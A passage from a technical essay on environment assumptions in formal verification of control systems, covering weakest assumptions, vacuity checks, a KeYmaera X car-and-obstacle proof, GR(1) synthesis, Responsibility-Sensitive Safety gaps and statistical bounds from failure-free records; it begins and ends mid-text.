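| Outside, with the lock | Never occurs | Outside, without the lock | Inside, with the lock | Forbidden |
| Inside, with the lock | Never occurs | Forbidden | Forbidden | Outside, with the lock |

The other program must acquire the lock before entering and must leave before releasing it. A programmer would have guessed this rule, but here there is also a proof that no weaker rule is enough. An environment that obeys the table cannot cause a violation, because the algorithm has already deleted every sequence of actions that would lead to one. If an environment can break the table, some sequence of moves by Writer turns that breach into a violation.

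A guess at the weakest assumption is not always right. Giannakopoulou and colleagues applied the algorithm to software for an experimental Mars rover at NASA. The model of one component, its locks and a property about a shared variable had 426 states, and the assumption had 12. They expected the assumption to be the usual rule about locks, but it was weaker. While the environment holds the lock, only the environment can change the variable, so the assumption does not need to restrict behaviour that contradicts this. For another property, the model had 524 states and the assumption had seven. A developer had suspected that the code violated this property but could not produce an example. The design of the rest of the software satisfied the assumption.

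Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, note that every finite-state component has a weakest assumption that an algorithm can construct. Removing ambiguity during the construction takes exponential time in the worst case, although little ambiguity remained by that step in the rover study. The 2002 method also handles only safety properties.

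The algorithm needs no model of the environment, so it can treat a component that nobody knows how to model as part of the environment. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this with a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. They divided the aircraft's distance from the centre line into three ranges and its heading into another three, which gives nine possible estimates, and allowed the network to output any of them at any time.

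One version of the assumption refers both to the aircraft's true position and to the network's estimates. It allows many wrong estimates, because safety does not require every estimate to be correct. For example, when the aircraft is in the right-hand range and pointing right, only one of the nine estimates is correct, but three are safe because they all make the controller turn left.

In operation, the aircraft does not know its true position, so Păsăreanu and colleagues computed another version of the assumption that mentions only the network's estimates. With nine possible estimates, the controller and aircraft had 99 states and this assumption had seven. With 101 ranges of distance, those numbers rose to 92,709 and 301, and the computation took 82 seconds. The estimates-only version is stricter because a sequence of estimates that is harmless from one true position may be dangerous from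 another. The researchers used error rates measured on 11,108 images to calculate how likely the network was to violate this version. The probability approached 1 as the run grew longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. A violation means only that the estimates no longer guarantee that the aircraft will stay on the taxiway, not that it has left.

### What a weaker assumption costs

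The weakest sufficient assumption covers at least as much of the real world as any other sufficient assumption, but it can make the checker's work harder. Suppose a version of the cruise control crashes only if two consecutive readings show both pedals pressed. Assuming "never both pedals" is enough to prevent the crash, but the weakest sufficient assumption is "never both pedals twice in a row".

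Four of the sixteen inputs contain both pedals, and twelve do not. Let aₙ be the number of sequences of n inputs that the weakest assumption allows. Such a sequence ends either in one of the twelve, after any allowed sequence, or in one of the four, immediately after one of the twelve. So

aₙ = 12aₙ₋₁ + 48aₙ₋₂, with a₀ = 1 and a₁ = 16

which gives 240, 3,648, 55,296 and then 838,656 sequences over five steps.

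| Assumption | Sequences over five steps | Share of all sequences | What the environment model must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never both pedals | 248,832 | 24% | Nothing |
| Never both pedals twice in a row | 838,656 | 80% | Whether the last reading had both pedals |

A driver who brushes both pedals for one reading violates the stronger assumption but not the weaker one. However, the weaker assumption requires the checker to distinguish two situations wherever it previously had one. That adds almost no work here, but ten independent facts of this kind could multiply the number of states by 1,024. An engineer may reasonably choose the stronger assumption to get a proof at all, provided the engineer records that reason.

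Computing the weakest assumption can also remove unnecessary assumptions. The ten-input model of the cruise control assumes that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. That assumption is irrelevant to a crash caused by pressing both pedals, so the algorithm would leave it out.

### Assumptions that a running system can check

A weakest assumption may mention things that the machine cannot sense, and it may fail only at the moment of the accident. *Introspective environment modelling*, as Seshia calls his approach, adds requirements to deal with both problems. Given a system S, a description Σ of the sensor readings that are physically possible, and a requirement Φ, the task is to find an assumption Ψ such that

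S satisfies Ψ ⇒ Φ in every environment consistent with Σ

Ψ may refer only to the system's own state, its sensor readings and its outputs. A program must be able to check Ψ quickly as the system runs, ideally with a fixed amount of memory. Ψ should fail well before Φ does, so that the system has time to respond.

The requirement itself may need rewriting. "Never hit anything" covers every object, including those the car cannot detect. For the lane example, Seshia replaces it with "hit nothing that the sensors now detect, for the next two seconds". The replacement is sound only if it implies the original requirement over those two seconds. It does in his example because he assumes that the lidar, a laser range sensor, covers the whole scene perfectly.

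Early warning requires a stronger assumption, which covers fewer sequences. In the cruise control that crashes on the second reading with both pedals pressed, the weakest assumption fails at the same step as the program. To get one step of warning, the engineer has to forbid the first such reading. The assumption becomes "never both pedals", and its coverage drops from 80% of five-step sequences to 24%. The monitor will then report many events that would have ended harmlessly.

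Seshia describes an algorithm for a simplified case, in which the tool designs the controller and the assumption together. The algorithm looks for a *counterstrategy*, a plan by which a hostile environment could force a failure whatever the controller did, and represents all such plans as a graph. It then finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight whose removal separates the starting states from the failures, using only edges at least T steps before a failure. Each removed edge becomes a rule of the form "whenever a is true, b is not true at the next step", which can be checked with only two consecutive readings.

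He demonstrates it on a road divided into numbered squares, where car A must keep car B in view while car C may cut in between them. With one step of warning, the algorithm produces three rules. Under one of them, if A, B and C are in squares 4, 6 and 1, then B and C must not move to squares 8 and 5 at the next step. If they do, a human driver should take over.

Seshia acknowledges that the graph becomes too large for realistic problems, that dividing a road into squares is not always meaningful, and that the sensor model is very simple. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) show in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* that when a tool must also design the controller, there is sometimes no unique weakest assumption. They also show that finding one is NP-hard in other cases, meaning no known method is fast on every large instance.

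### How far the environment may deviate

Once an engineer knows the weakest assumption, comparing it with the expected environment shows how much room for error the system has. Zhang and colleagues define the robustness of a machine as

Δ = beh(W) − beh(E)

where beh(W) is the set of behaviours that the weakest assumption allows and beh(E) is the set that the designers expect. Δ therefore contains the unexpected behaviours under which the property still holds. There may be infinitely many, so their tool groups them by the point at which the environment leaves the expected path and the action with which it does so.

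They used this to test a repair to the radiation machine. In the new design, B has no effect until the machine has finished changing modes. The tool found three groups of operator behaviour that the new design tolerates and the old one does not, including the sequence X, Up, E, Enter, B. It found none that only the old design tolerates. This is stronger evidence than checking only the one known mistake, because a repair can fix one sequence and break another.

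In a comparison of two network protocols, a simple protocol that relies on a perfect connection tolerated four groups of deviations, when the team had expected none. All four involved a corrupted control bit. The stated property required only that inputs and outputs alternate, and did not mention the bit. A tolerated deviation is thus harmless only with respect to the stated property. The other protocol, designed for unreliable connections, tolerated 107 groups. In eight of these, the sender received acknowledgements that the receiver had never sent, which matched none of the faults the team had modelled.

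*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) describes deviations as transitions added to the environment's automaton. It defines the largest sets of transitions that engineers can add without breaking the property. In the paper's smallest example, the controller permits only the action *a*, and the property allows *a* to happen at most twice. This example has three largest sets. Each is safe on its own, but adding any two together makes it possible for *a* to happen a third time, so engineers who test deviations one at a time can miss a dangerous combination.

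The method can also show that one design is more robust than another when ordinary model checking finds both safe. The Therac-20, the Therac-25's predecessor, had hardware that blocked an X-ray until a protective part was in place. Models of both machines are safe if nurses follow the expected procedure, but only the Therac-20 remains safe if a nurse chooses the electron beam, then goes back and switches to X-rays. Changing the Therac-25's software to ignore all keys until the part is in place made the two equally robust. In a study of a pump for pain medicine, the tool found that the pump tolerated no deviation in which someone unexpectedly unplugged it. The original verification had succeeded because the expected procedure never included unplugging the pump during treatment.

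Testing every set of added transitions quickly becomes impossible. An environment with five states and four actions has 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 possible transitions, which form about 10³⁰ sets. Meira-Góes and colleagues avoid most of this work by treating the choice of transitions as a control problem and skipping redundant cases. Their tool finished every case study in under five seconds, though its worst case is still exponential. When it did not skip redundant cases, every case study exceeded a five-minute limit.

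Both definitions of robustness cover only safety properties. An environment that does less than expected can break a liveness property but not a safety property. For example, a nurse who never presses B causes no overdose, but the patient never gets the treatment.

### Mining assumptions from simulation

All these calculations need a model with a manageable number of states, but engineers often have only a simulation of a physical system, with continuous signals and complicated equations. They can then *mine* an assumption by running the simulation on many inputs, labeling each run by whether it met the requirement, and searching for a formula that separates the successes from the failures.

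*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) builds on EPIcuRus, an earlier tool of this kind. Genetic programming searches for formulas by repeatedly varying and recombining the best ones found so far. A formula that fits every simulated run may still allow an untried input that causes a failure, so a model checker is needed to test whether the formula guarantees the requirement throughout the model. If the model is too large for the checker, the mined assumption remains unproven, supported only by the simulated runs.

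Mining can also exclude too much. If the simulations never included a harmless combination of inputs, the mined assumption may exclude it. A mined assumption also describes what the simulated system needs from its surroundings, so an error in the simulated brakes leads to an error in the assumption about other drivers.

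## Checking that the assumptions do not make the proof empty

We can find some faults in a set of assumptions without comparing them with a real road. The most obvious is a contradiction. Suppose one engineer assumes that the cruise control's driver is always pressing exactly one pedal, and another assumes that the driver touches neither. No input satisfies both assumptions, so the environment model generates no inputs and M, the set of traces the program can produce against it, is empty. The empty set is a subset of every property P, so M ⊆ P holds whatever the program does, and logicians call such a proof *vacuous*.

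An engineer can catch a complete contradiction in the assumptions by asking the tool for a single run. Assumptions that allow many runs, but none that test the requirement, are harder to spot.

### Requests that never arrive

The textbook example is the property "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which engineers write as

G(request → F grant)

where G means "at every step" and F means "now or at some later step". If the model never produces a request, the property holds however badly the system would treat one. Beer and colleagues worked out how to detect this automatically for a limited class of properties, and Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to a much richer logic in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking*. The tool replaces one part of the formula with whichever constant, true or false, makes the formula hardest to satisfy, and then runs the model checker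 again.

- Replacing "F grant" with false gives a formula that means "no request ever arrives". If the model satisfies this too, the original property passed only because there were no requests.
- Replacing "request" with true gives "grants keep coming for ever". If the model satisfies this, the system issues grants whether or not anyone asks, and the request plays no part in the result.

If the model fails the harder formula, an engineer can read the counterexample to see how the model satisfies the original property. A counterexample to "no request ever arrives" is a run that contains a request, and because the original property holds, the run must also contain a grant. Kupferman and Vardi call such a run an interesting witness.

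Vacuity checking takes roughly one more run of the model checker for each part of the formula. It becomes much harder in some logics when the same part occurs several times, according to results collected in *LASA* (2025), which applies the check to chip security properties written with a language model's help. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that commercial model checkers now include the check as a standard step.

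The ten-input model of the cruise control easily produces a vacuous proof. Under one rule, if the driver presses the accelerator when accelerating is unsafe, the agent must not accelerate. But the model assumes that drivers never do this, so the requirement holds trivially, and a faulty agent that always obeyed the pedal would also pass. A vacuity check detects the problem immediately.

It would not report the same fault in the property that Dennis, Fisher and colleagues verified, which is that the agent accelerates only when it believes `safe`. The faulty agent satisfies this property in the ten-input model too, because there the driver presses the accelerator only when `safe` is true. But the agent accelerates in some runs and `safe` is false in others, so the model satisfies neither of the formulas that the replacements produce. To find the fault, the engineer has to ask what the agent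 contributes to the proof.

### A car and an obstacle in differential dynamic logic

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn that question into something a theorem prover can settle. They expanded the work in a journal version, *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (2024). *Differential dynamic logic* describes programs that control continuous physical motion. Positions and speeds can take infinitely many values, so the engineer builds a proof with a tool called KeYmaera X instead of exploring states one by one. The notation is compact:

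| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value e |
| x := \* | Set x to any number |
| ?P | Carry on if P is true, otherwise discard this run |
| α; β | Do α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Do either α or β |
| α\* | Repeat α any number of times |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | Let x change continuously at the rate f(x) while Q stays true |
| [α]P | P is true after every run of α that was not discarded |
| ⟨α⟩P | P is true after at least one such run |

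An assumption about the environment takes the form "e := \*; ?P", which sets e to any number and discards the run unless P is true. A claim of the form [α]P covers only the runs that are not discarded, so an assumption can hide a fault by discarding the runs in which the fault occurs.

The example is a car at position x with speed v, which must never pass an obstacle at position c. The formula to prove is

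init → [(env; aux; ctrl; plant)\*] (x ≤ c)

where init says that the car starts at rest, no farther along the road than the obstacle. The four components run in turn:

- `env` places the obstacle anywhere that satisfies c − x ≥ v²/2b. Here b is the car's normal braking limit, so v²/2b is its braking distance.
- `aux` is the ordinary driving software, which requests any acceleration between −b and A.
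- `ctrl` is the safety controller. It accepts the request if c − x ≥ vT + AT²/2, and otherwise brakes harder than b.
- `plant` moves the car for at most T seconds.

The assumption in `env` is reasonable, since no controller can stop for an obstacle that appears right in front of a moving car. The controller, however, is faulty because it ensures only that the car will not reach the obstacle within the next T seconds, not that the car can still stop after that.

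To prove that a loop meets a requirement, the engineer supplies a *loop invariant* ζ, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after each pass, and implies the requirement. The obvious choice here is the requirement itself, x ≤ c. With this invariant, KeYmaera X proves the faulty controller safe in two versions of the model.

### A controller with nothing to do

In one version, `aux` includes the extra assumption that the driving software never requests an acceleration that would take the car farther than its braking distance in the next T seconds. Since `env` already keeps the obstacle at least that far away, the car can't reach it whatever the controller does.

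The extra assumption is so restrictive that the car in this model never moves. The car starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero, so the software may not request any forward movement. Checking that at least one run meets the requirement would not reveal this problem, because a car that never moves cannot hit anything. Selvaraj and colleagues warn that this simpler test catches complete contradictions but misses overly restrictive models like this one.

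Their own test removes the controller. If the invariant survives without `ctrl`, the proof has established nothing about it. The engineer must therefore also prove that there is some state in which

ζ ∧ ⟨env; aux; plant⟩ ¬ζ

or in words, a state that satisfies the invariant but from which the car, without its controller, could break it. In the over-tight model no such state exists, and KeYmaera X proves as much. For large models, Selvaraj and colleagues give a stricter condition that is easier to diagnose. It asks first for a request from `aux` that would break the invariant if carried out, and then for a movement of the car that does not restore it.

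This check is weak because one such state is enough to pass. A controller with several rules will pass if the proof needs at least one of them, even if it never tests the rest. An engineer could find the untested rules by weakening each rule in turn and checking whether the proof still holds. In the cruise control, the ten-input proof still holds when the agent can obey the accelerator even if `safe` is false, so the proof doesn't test the rule that forbids this.

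### An obstacle that moves out of the way

Without the extra assumption, the controller matters, because the driving software can request an acceleration that would make the car hit the obstacle. KeYmaera X still proves the faulty controller safe. If the controller accepts a request, the car travels at most vT + AT²/2, which is no more than the gap. If it brakes, the car stops within v²/2b, and `env` guarantees that the gap is at least that large.

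Following Selvaraj and colleagues, take T = 1 second, A = 2 and b = 3 metres per second squared, and a car at rest 1 metre from the obstacle.

1. The driving software requests an acceleration of 1.8. The controller compares the gap of 1 metre with 0 + 2/2 = 1 and accepts.
2. One second later the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 metres per second. It has not reached the obstacle, so the invariant still holds.
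3. The braking distance is now 1.8²/6 = 0.54 metres, but the obstacle is only 0.1 metres away.
4. On the next pass, `env` discards every run in which the obstacle is nearer than 0.54 metres. In the runs that remain, the obstacle has moved from 1 metre to at least 1.44.

On a real road, the obstacle could be a parked van. Stopping within 0.1 metres would take a deceleration of 16.2 metres per second squared, well beyond an ordinary car's brakes. The engineer meant the assumption to exclude obstacles that appear too suddenly, but the model applies it again on every pass, even to an obstacle that has been there all along. In an extreme case, the same mistake would allow a proof that a car that never brakes is safe, because the model would assume that every obstacle moves aside in time. A run-time monitor would detect that the parked van violates the assumption, but only after the controller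 had let the car accelerate towards it.

Selvaraj and colleagues call this environment *friendly* and say that the controller *exploits* it. Their remedy requires the engineer to list the changes that the environment must always be free to make, as a relation R. For the car, R says that the obstacle may stay where it is or move farther away. Write s for the state of the car and e for the current position of the obstacle. The extra condition is

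∀s ∀e ∀e₁ ( ζ(s, e) ∧ R(e, e₁) → ⟨env⟩ (e = e₁) )

so whenever the invariant holds, at least one run of `env` makes each change on the list. If this condition holds and each pass preserves the invariant, the controller is not exploiting the environment with respect to R.

*Proof.* Suppose the invariant holds and R allows a change from e to e₁. By the extra condition, some run of `env` makes that change and is not discarded. Every pass that starts from the invariant and is not discarded ends with the invariant still true, so this one does too. The controller therefore preserves the invariant after every change that R allows. ∎

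The invariant x ≤ c fails the condition, because it admits the state reached in step 2, from which the obstacle cannot stay put. A stronger invariant, v² ≤ 2b(c − x), says that the car can always still stop, and it meets the condition. But the faulty controller does not preserve it: after step 2, v² is 3.24 and 2b(c − x) is only 0.6. A corrected controller accepts a request only if the gap also leaves room to stop afterwards,

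c − x ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2b

which in the example means a gap of at least 1.67 metres.

| Model | Loop invariant | Ordinary proof | Proof with the extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller has nothing to do | x ≤ c | Succeeds | Fails |
| Controller exploits the environment | x ≤ c | Succeeds | Fails |
| Controller exploits the environment | v² ≤ 2b(c − x) | Fails | Fails |
| Corrected controller | x ≤ c | Succeeds | Fails |
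| Corrected controller | v² ≤ 2b(c − x) | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The fourth row is a false alarm. The corrected controller is safe, but the weaker invariant is not enough to prove that it doesn't exploit the environment. When a check fails, the engineer therefore has to examine the invariant as well as the controller. Control theory can help with finding the invariant. The stronger invariant describes the largest set of states from which some sequence of accelerations can keep the car short of the obstacle, and formulas for such sets already exist for several simple kinds of motion.

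A quicker fix for the friendly environment is to replace `env` with (env ∪ ?true), which always allows the obstacle to stay where it is. Selvaraj and colleagues prove that this amounts to including "no change" in R. They prefer the general condition because larger models may need more complicated defaults, which introduce new mistakes. They also checked an existing model of the European Train Control System against both of their conditions, and the model met them.

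### Controllers that make their own assumptions false

The car's controller exploited its environment because somebody wrote the wrong test into it. In *reactive synthesis*, a tool constructs the controller from a specification that says "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds". An implication is also true when its first half is false, so a controller that can force the assumption to fail meets the specification without delivering the guarantee. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues compare such a controller to a coach who promises to win if none of the players gets hurt, and then injures one in the last few minutes.

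Their technical example again uses requests and grants. The assumption is that the environment keeps making requests forever, but waits for a grant after each one before making another. The guarantee is that the controller grants every request at the next step. A controller that never grants anything meets this specification, because after the first request the environment must either stop making requests or make another before a grant, and both break the assumption.

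GR(1), a widely used specification format for which synthesis is comparatively fast, closes part of this loophole. It requires the controller to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. If a guarantee requires a grant at the next step, a controller that withholds the grant fails, because the environment has not yet violated an assumption. But if the guarantee requires only that a grant come eventually, no finite trace can show that it has failed, and the controller that never grants anything is acceptable again.

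Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show that a real tool can satisfy a specification by making its assumption false. Their maze has two rows of three cells, connected only in the middle column. A robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and a second robot, treated as a moving obstacle, is assumed to keep visiting the other two. A sensible robot would wait for the obstacle to clear the middle and then cross. The synthesis tool slugs instead produced a robot that parks forever in one of the obstacle's corners or in the middle passage. This robot doesn't keep visiting its own corners, but the specification still holds because the obstacle can't keep visiting its corners either.

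The remedy is to require a *non-conflicting* controller. Let L be the set of runs possible with the controller, A the set of runs that satisfy the environment's assumption, and pfx the set of finite beginnings of those runs. The requirement is

pfx(L) = pfx(L ∩ A)

At every point, it must still be possible for the environment to satisfy its assumption. The usual algorithm finds winning states with three nested loops, but it does not distinguish between states where the robot can reach its own goal and states where it can only keep the obstacle from reaching one. Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth loop that distinguishes these two kinds of state. The number of steps still grows with the square of the number of states.

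In their experiments, the usual algorithm produced controllers that blocked the obstacle in every version of the original maze. For the maze with 3 columns and 20 rows, the usual algorithm took 21 seconds to produce a controller with 64 states, while the new algorithm took 201 seconds and produced one with 5,799. This comparison favors the usual algorithm, because parking the robot to block the obstacle is a much simpler task. When the researchers let the obstacle jump over the robot, so it could not be blocked, the usual algorithm needed 3,926 states and the new one 6,000.

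Non-conflictingness, like "the system can always be restarted", concerns which futures remain possible, so the containment argument does not carry it over to the real environment. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that must return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can go on to the upper right. Their robot, waiting in the middle, would block the obstacle's way back.

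Bloem and colleagues describe a stricter test that needs no new synthesis algorithm. The engineer swaps the roles of controller and environment, then asks the tool whether the environment could satisfy its assumptions whatever the controller did. If it could, no controller can force those assumptions to fail. The maze fails this test even though a good controller exists for it.

### Assumptions that pass and are still false

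Passing these checks shows that the proof is not empty. The situations that the requirement mentions arise in the model, the controller makes a difference in at least one of them, and it does not meet the requirement by forcing the environment to violate the assumptions. A model can pass all of these checks even if its assumptions are false in the real environment.

*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a small robot forklift whose specification assumed that whenever the robot turned, its distance sensor would read clear at the next step. This assumption is consistent, and the controller cannot falsify it in the model, because the sensor can always read clear. The developers inspected the synthesised controller and found nothing wrong, but in a real room the robot drove into a corner, turned 90 degrees, faced the other wall and stopped. Assuming only that turning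 eventually leads to a clear reading would have allowed for the corner, but this was still too strong. Under that assumption, a blocked robot turned once and then stood waiting for the obstacle to disappear. The developers found a realistic version of the assumption too complicated to write in GR(1).

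## Testing the assumptions against recorded behaviour before deployment

The ten-input model of the cruise control assumes that drivers never press both pedals at once and that they accelerate only when it is safe. An engineer can compare both assumptions with recordings of real drivers before anyone relies on the proof.

### Drivers who press the wrong pedal

Drivers in the United States cause about 16,000 crashes a year by confusing the pedals, according to *Don't Make the Mistake of Accelerator for Brake*, a page by the driver-safety company eDriving about a warning from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The figure covers drivers who step on the accelerator instead of the brake, whose foot slips from one to the other, or who press both when they mean to brake. The country has more than 200 million licensed drivers, so this is fewer than one crash a year for every 12,500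 of them.

That shows that "never" is false, but not how often drivers violate either assumption. There is no separate figure for pressing both pedals. A driver who does so in an empty car park and stops in time violates the assumption without appearing in any crash file, so the true rate must be higher than the crash rate. However, the trade-press report *NHTSA Safety Advisory Targets “Pedal Error”* notes that most of these mistakes happen at very low speeds, for example while parking. Few drivers have cruise control on then.

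Researchers have usually found pedal errors by searching crash narratives for keywords and reading the matches by hand. *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior Using Event Data Recorders* proposes using event data recorders, which store pedal positions and speed from the seconds before a crash. Drivers who believe they are braking in an emergency push hard, so a hard push on the accelerator just before impact suggests that the driver pressed the wrong pedal. These recordings are much closer than crash narratives to the signal that the cruise control receives, but they still cover only crashes. Estimating the rate of pedal errors per trip would require continuous pedal recordings from ordinary driving.

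The rate also depends on the driver and the car. Collins, Evans and Hughes (2015), in *Driver Brake and Accelerator Controls and Pedal Misapplication Rates in North Carolina*, measured the pedals of 32 car models and compared them with the state's crash records. Pedal and seating dimensions alone explained 48% of the variation in error rates between models. Adding the drivers' average age and height raised this to 94%. Some of that fit may be luck, because there were only 32 models and many combinations of variables to choose from, but it is still a reason not to use one rate for all drivers and cars.

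Regulators already reject the assumption that drivers always press the pedal they intend to. In Japan, older drivers are eight times more likely than others to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'*. The Japanese government proposed an international rule, which became UN Regulation 175. It sets conditions for approving systems that detect an obstacle in front of or behind the car and suppress sudden acceleration towards it. The regulation came into force on 23 June 2025, and the United Nations' treaty record (2024) lists 59 parties.

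An engineer can't yet rely on the regulation to make the assumption hold. In November 2025, Canada presented 14 real pedal-error collisions to the group drafting a related global rule. Only a few would have triggered a system built to Regulation 175, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. As of May 2026, no vehicle had been certified under the regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)*, 2026). Some drivers also accelerate into danger while pressing the pedal they intended, as McGee did in Key Largo.

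### Limits on how other drivers brake

An engineer who can't assume that other drivers behave well can still assume limits on how badly they behave, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) does. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and describe it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS aims to ensure that an automated car never causes an accident. The car could still be in one, since a car boxed in on all sides can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

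For one car following another, RSS assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than B. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerates at no more than a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. If the rear car's speed is v and the front car's is w, the safe gap is

d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B)

The first three terms inside the brackets add up to the longest distance the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last term is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, gives example values of ρ = 0.3 seconds, and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the rear car needs up to 59.1 metres to stop and the front car needs at least 25, so the safe gap is 34.1 metres.

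If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and a rear car that responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the model allows will hit it. A rear car that brakes at 8 m/s² after the same delay stops about 21 metres behind it. One false limit may therefore do no harm if the cars stay well within the others.

IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) cites regulations as precedents for choosing the value of B. A German rule lets designers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, which would raise the gap in the example to 39.1 metres. The overview also cites a UN rule on lane-keeping systems that classes braking above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre, but that rule concerns the automated car's own braking and is poor evidence of how hard other vehicles brake.

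This work led to the standard IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022), which lists the minimum assumptions that designers must consider in various traffic situations. For a vehicle following another, for example, they must set a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead is assumed to brake. The limits should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. A companion document from 2024 gives guidance on choosing and validating the values. IEEE's working group excludes perception errors from the standard and says that complying with it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

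In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) tried to get the limits from almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen. The video showed 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. They used a program to find four situations adapted from the standard, and took the largest value in the data as the limit. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the vehicle ahead never braked harder than 2.01 metres per second squared.

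Setting a limit this way is risky. With B = 2.01 and the other example values unchanged, the RSS formula gives a safe gap of zero at the campus speed limit of 50 km/h, because a car braking at that rate takes 48 metres to stop. Any ordinary car can brake several times harder, but no driver needed to during those three hours.

A limit set at the recorded maximum will fail regularly even if nothing about the road changes. If n recorded cases and one future case are all drawn from the same traffic, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to contain the hardest braking, so the future case exceeds the recorded maximum with probability 1/(n + 1). For 328 recorded cases, that is one in 329.

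*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) analysed the Waymo Open Motion data set, which has over 100,000 twenty-second recordings from six American cities. Just over half of drivers strictly kept a three-second gap, and almost 80% kept at least three-quarters of it on average. Drivers with nobody close ahead counted as keeping the gap, so compliance among those following someone must have been lower.

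Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, checked RSS rules against recorded traffic and found that human drivers did not break them often. They say that this holds for the traffic they selected and for fast reactions. With the 0.3-second response time assumed in the example, the RSS gap at 20 metres per second was 34.1 metres, so a driver could break the three-second rule, which requires 60 metres, and still satisfy RSS. With a response time of one second, the RSS gap rises to 56.5 metres, and many more drivers would fall short.

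Choosing very cautious values doesn't solve the problem either. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for a software library that implements RSS, says the library uses the same fixed limits for every car because an automated car can't find out what each nearby car is capable of. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that real conditions vary too widely for fixed limits. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared while the car ahead can still brake at 8, the safe gap in the example grows to about 193 metres. A car that always kept such a gap would be useless in traffic. The paper considers dividing driving conditions into narrow sets, each with its own limits. The proof then also assumes that the car has correctly identified which set it is in.

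### What a clean record shows

Let F be the event that a trip ends in failure, and A the event that every assumption holds throughout it. If the proof is sound, F and A never happen together. Hence

P(F) = P(F and not A) ≤ P(not A)

If A contains everything the proof depends on, the chance of failure is at most the chance that some assumption in A is false. An engineer can therefore bound the chance of failure by bounding the chance of a false assumption.

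Suppose the engineer examines n independent trips and finds no violation. If each trip has probability p of containing one, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean trips, the bound is about 0.1% per trip. The true rate could be zero, but the record can't show that. A fleet making a million trips a day could have a thousand violations a day and still be within this bound. With one violation in the 3,000 trips, the bound would be about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

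The same bound applies when the engineer uses the largest value in n recorded cases as the limit, as Certad and colleagues did. If their 328 cases were independent, up to 0.9% of future cases could still exceed the limit, at 95% confidence.

If the engineer checks all the assumptions on the same trips and finds no violations, a single bound applies to the chance that any of them fails on a trip. But if the engineer checks each assumption on a different data set, the bounds must be added together, and so must the chances that each bound is wrong. For example, five assumptions, each with a violation rate bounded at 0.1% with 95% confidence, give a total bound of 0.5% with a guaranteed confidence of only 75%.

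Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue against proving safety by driving. They take the human rate of fatal accidents as one per million hours and want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take on the order of a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. For 95% confidence, the 3/n rule triples this to 90 billion miles. They add that any change to the planning software would mean starting again, and conclude that guaranteeing safety requires a formal model.

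Showing by counting that a model's assumptions fail less than once in a billion hours takes as many failure-free hours of data as showing the same failure rate for the automated car itself. But data about the assumptions are easier to collect. Engineers can record how hard people brake in ordinary traffic without putting an automated car on the road, and they can keep using the recordings when the car's software changes.

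Testing assumptions against recorded behaviour works only if people behave the same way around the new software as they did in the recordings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this point about simulators. A simulator may match reality closely for one way of driving, but once in a hundred million times a new version of the software may do something odd that confuses human drivers and that nobody thought to simulate. Recordings of human drivers interacting only with each other have the same weakness.

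The 3/n rule also fails if the trips are not independent. Imagine that the 3,000 trips come from 30 drivers who made 100 each, and that some people habitually rest a foot on each pedal. If a driver either always does this or never does, the record contains 30 pieces of evidence, and the share of drivers with the habit could be as high as 9.5%. Most habits are less rigid. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of observations as

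n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

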